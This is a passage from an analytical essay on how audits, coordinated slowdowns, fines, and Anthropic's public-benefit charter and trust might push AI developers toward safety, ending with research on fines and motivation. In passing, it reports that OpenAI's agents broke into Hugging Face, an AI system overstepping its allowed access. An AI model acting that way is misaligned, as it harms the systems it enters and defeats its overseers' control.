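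Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that audits of AI developers could provide. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so a developer determined to deceive its auditors might succeed for now.

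A developer can also look for a lenient auditor. Suppose each auditor has a 60 per cent chance of failing a careless company, and the company may ask five of them and publish only the report it likes best. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all five fail it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, so it has about a 92 per cent chance of getting a good report. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. They also want alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Accenture could lose a lot of business if it reported something Anthropic didn't like.

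A good audit gives a developer a commercial reason to fix faults that customers care about but can't detect. It does less for people who aren't customers. A bank may still buy a model after learning that it is safe for banks but could help someone attack a hospital. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to require audits of the AI they buy for sensitive work. Insurers could also use the findings to set premiums.

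Talented engineers are another audience for an audit, and developers compete hard for them. Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing about it from a few people. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, in the newsletter thezvi, supports the idea but cautions that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then copy whatever sounds good in an interview, and an audit would help show whether the practice works.

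### Slowing down together

Audits can also show developers whether their rivals are being careful, which matters because a developer that slows down alone can lose customers. If a delay would cost a developer $1 billion, mostly in customers lost to a rival, and bring it only $0.6 billion in benefits, it won't delay by itself. If the rival had to delay too, neither would take the other's customers and each might lose only $0.2 billion, so both would be better off under a common rule. But if the delay cost each of them $2 billion even when both waited, they would oppose the rule although the public might still need it, because a common rule stops them from losing customers to each other but doesn't make them care about outsiders.

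In September, Amodei (2026) called for restraint of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, he thought, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

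He proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

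An agreement between competitors to develop AI more slowly might be illegal in the United States. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courcould treat it as an unlawful restriction on output or innovation. The existing exemption for joint research would protect the developers only in part. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop developers from testing each other's models or sharing accident reports. He suggests that Congress and regulators state clearly which kinds of cooperation they allow. They would have to write these rules carefully, because companies allowed to delay new models together could use the delay to charge more for old ones.

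*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a narrower agreement. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause and notify other developers, which would pause related work until they had suitable safeguards. This would delay developers less than slowing down all the time, but it would give them a reason not to look very hard for dangerous capabilities.

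By November, Amodei was asking for legislation that would require developers to assess a new model's risks before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. Government-approved auditors would test the model, evaluators would work inside the company, and the authorities could stop a developer from training or using a model that didn't meet safety standards suited to its abilities. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

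Anthropic took some smaller steps alone. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new leading model to build better ones. Its proposed law would make everyone wait at least four times as long. One would expect these steps from a company that thinks caution is worthwhile but can't be very cautious while its rivals carry on, but also from one that wants credit for caution while giving up little.

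Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. It still concludes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

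### Penalties that don't wait for an accident

A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule before anybody is hurt, while the company still has money. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. California's SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

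Suppose a developer with a turnover of $40 billion could gain $0.4 billion by skipping a legally required test. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.2 billion, which would deter the developer if it thought the chance of being fined was more than one in three. California's penalty of $1 million would not deter it, even if the penalty were certain. The comparison is a little unfair to California's law, which is mainly about disclosure, and a developer that publishes a false account of its safety work also risks its reputation.

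The White House Accord on Super Intelligence carries no such penalties. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If the developers are in a stag hunt, where each would choose to be careful if it trusted the others to be careful too, a public promise and an honest auditor may be enough. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each will do better by breaking the promise, so the accord will hold only while they give up little by keeping it.

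### Whom the rules protect

Rules that slow everybody down may also protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but argues that Anthropic is winning the race and shouldn't decide how the government regulates it. The American Conservative predicts that the rules would create a cartel, because only rich companies could afford to comply. It also says that models anyone can download may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

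The usual reply is that small companies should be exempt. An earlier Lawfare discussion notes Amodei's repeated insistence that the law should spare new companies that aren't working on the most advanced models. An article in the Financial Express suggests light requirements for less capable systems and tougher ones for systems that can act more independently. Such exemptions would protect a start-up that makes a scheduling assistant, but not a company a few months behind the leaders, which is the sort of competitor the leaders have most reason to fear. Exempting that company too would defeat the purpose of the rules, because its next model may be as dangerous as theirs.

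A rule that benefits the company proposing it can still be a good rule, since most of the arrangements in this section are meant to make safety profitable for somebody. But the company's interest does give legislators a good reason to write the rules themselves and to look closely at parts that help leading companies without making anyone safer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also in thezvi, describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In his November essay, Amodei instead asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, which is easier to defend as a safety measure.

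### A public purpose in the charter

A charter can add to a company's aims, whereas insurance and fines only change what it must do to achieve them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance investors' interests against a wider good. Since an early revision, the purpose in its charter has been to develop AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026).

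If profit and the public good were the same thing, the directors would have nothing to balance. Suppose they treat each dollar of harm to outsiders as a loss of *w* dollars to the company. The three months of testing would reduce the expected harm to outsiders by $10 billion and the company's own expected loss by $0.6 billion. The directors will therefore accept a delay that costs *C* billion dollars if

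0.6 + 10*w* ≥ *C*.

If the delay costs $1 billion, the directors will wait even if they count harm to outsiders at only 4 cents in the dollar. If it costs $5 billion, they need to count that harm at 44 cents. Only directors who count it in full, with *w* = 1, will wait whenever waiting is best for everyone. A second aim can therefore change many decisions even if the directors give it little weight, but it won't change them when safety is expensive enough.

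Anthropic's prospectus treats benefiting humanity and making a profit as separate aims. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 mentions of the "Company Purpose" and reports a warning that the company may not achieve it. Tech Trenches quotes another warning, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Investors would not need this warning if safety and profit always coincided. A company founded to benefit humanity could please its shareholders by putting profit first, even if, as a eudaimonist could say, it fails by its own standards whenever it does so.

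The outcome then depends on who does the balancing. The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special share that they can't sell and that pays them nothing. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders, including the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must approve the choice. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the seven founders also have 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain matters.

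This arrangement protects the company from impatient investors better than it protects the public from the founders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in thezvi, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The founders may use their power well, and their promise to give away 80 per cent of their wealth weakens their personal reason to put profit first, though they might still want the company to win. But people outside the company can't make them keep to its purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for failing to balance profit and purpose, and shareholders have little reason to sue over decisions that favour profit.

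According to HeadTopics, Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. Until then, a company that pursues both profit and public benefit may behave just like one that pursues only profit.

### When a fine becomes a price

A moralist may worry that paying people to do right will weaken the conscience that used to motivate them. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that expected parents to collect their children by 4 p.m. For four weeks the researchers only counted how many parents came late. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine.

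After the six centres introduced the fine, the number of late parents there rose over the next few weeks and settled at almost twice its original level, even though a selfish parent should have been late less often once lateness cost money. Nothing similar happened at the other four centres. The six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but just as many parents came late during the remaining four weeks of the study as when the fine was in place.

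The moralist's explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine led them to see her time as something they could buy, and removing it did not bring the guilt back. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that an egoist could accept. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the centre would do if they were often late, and it might have refused to keep their child. They learned from the fine that lateness would cost only 10 shekels. If so, the fine made them less afraid of being late without changing how guilty they felt. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

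Other research suggests that the size of a payment matters. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students a 50-question test. Students who got nothing extra for correct answers averaged about 28 correct, while those paid a tenth of a shekel for each averaged only 23. Those paid one shekel averaged about 35, and paying three shekels did not raise the average further. The smallest payment seems to have made students feel badly paid for their effort, whereas the larger ones more than made up for any motive they displaced.

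Payments don't always displace good motives. *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim, 2013) reviewed field studies of 19 rewards for giving blood and found that 18 of them increased donations. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes, 2012) reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives can weaken or strengthen people's concern for others. The effect depends partly on what people take the incentive to mean. Bowles later contrasted the Haifa fine with Ireland's 2002 tax on plastic bags, which was also small but cut bag use by about 90 per cent. The Irish government had first run a public campaign about litter, so shoppers could see the tax as a reminder of why bags were harmful, whereas the parents in Haifa got no explanation with their fine.

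None of these experiments involved AI developers, and a company has no conscience apart from its employees'. Still, a small fine could change how those employees argue. A researcher who used to say that releasing an untested model was wrong may end up discussing whether the release is worth a $1 million fine. A regulator's order to stop training would be harder to treat as a price, because the company can't pay to ignore it.

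Displacement could do harm in the case of the trustee whose sense of duty and hope of future business each counted for 6. Together these outweighed the 10 she had to give up to return a deposit. If the prospect of payment halved her sense of duty, the total would be 6 + 3 = 9, and she would keep the money. A larger reward would lead her to return deposits that the heirs know about, but not secret ones, which she would now be less likely to return than if nobody had ever offered to pay her. A developer's employees are in the same position when they find a fault that no auditor, insurer or regulator would discover.
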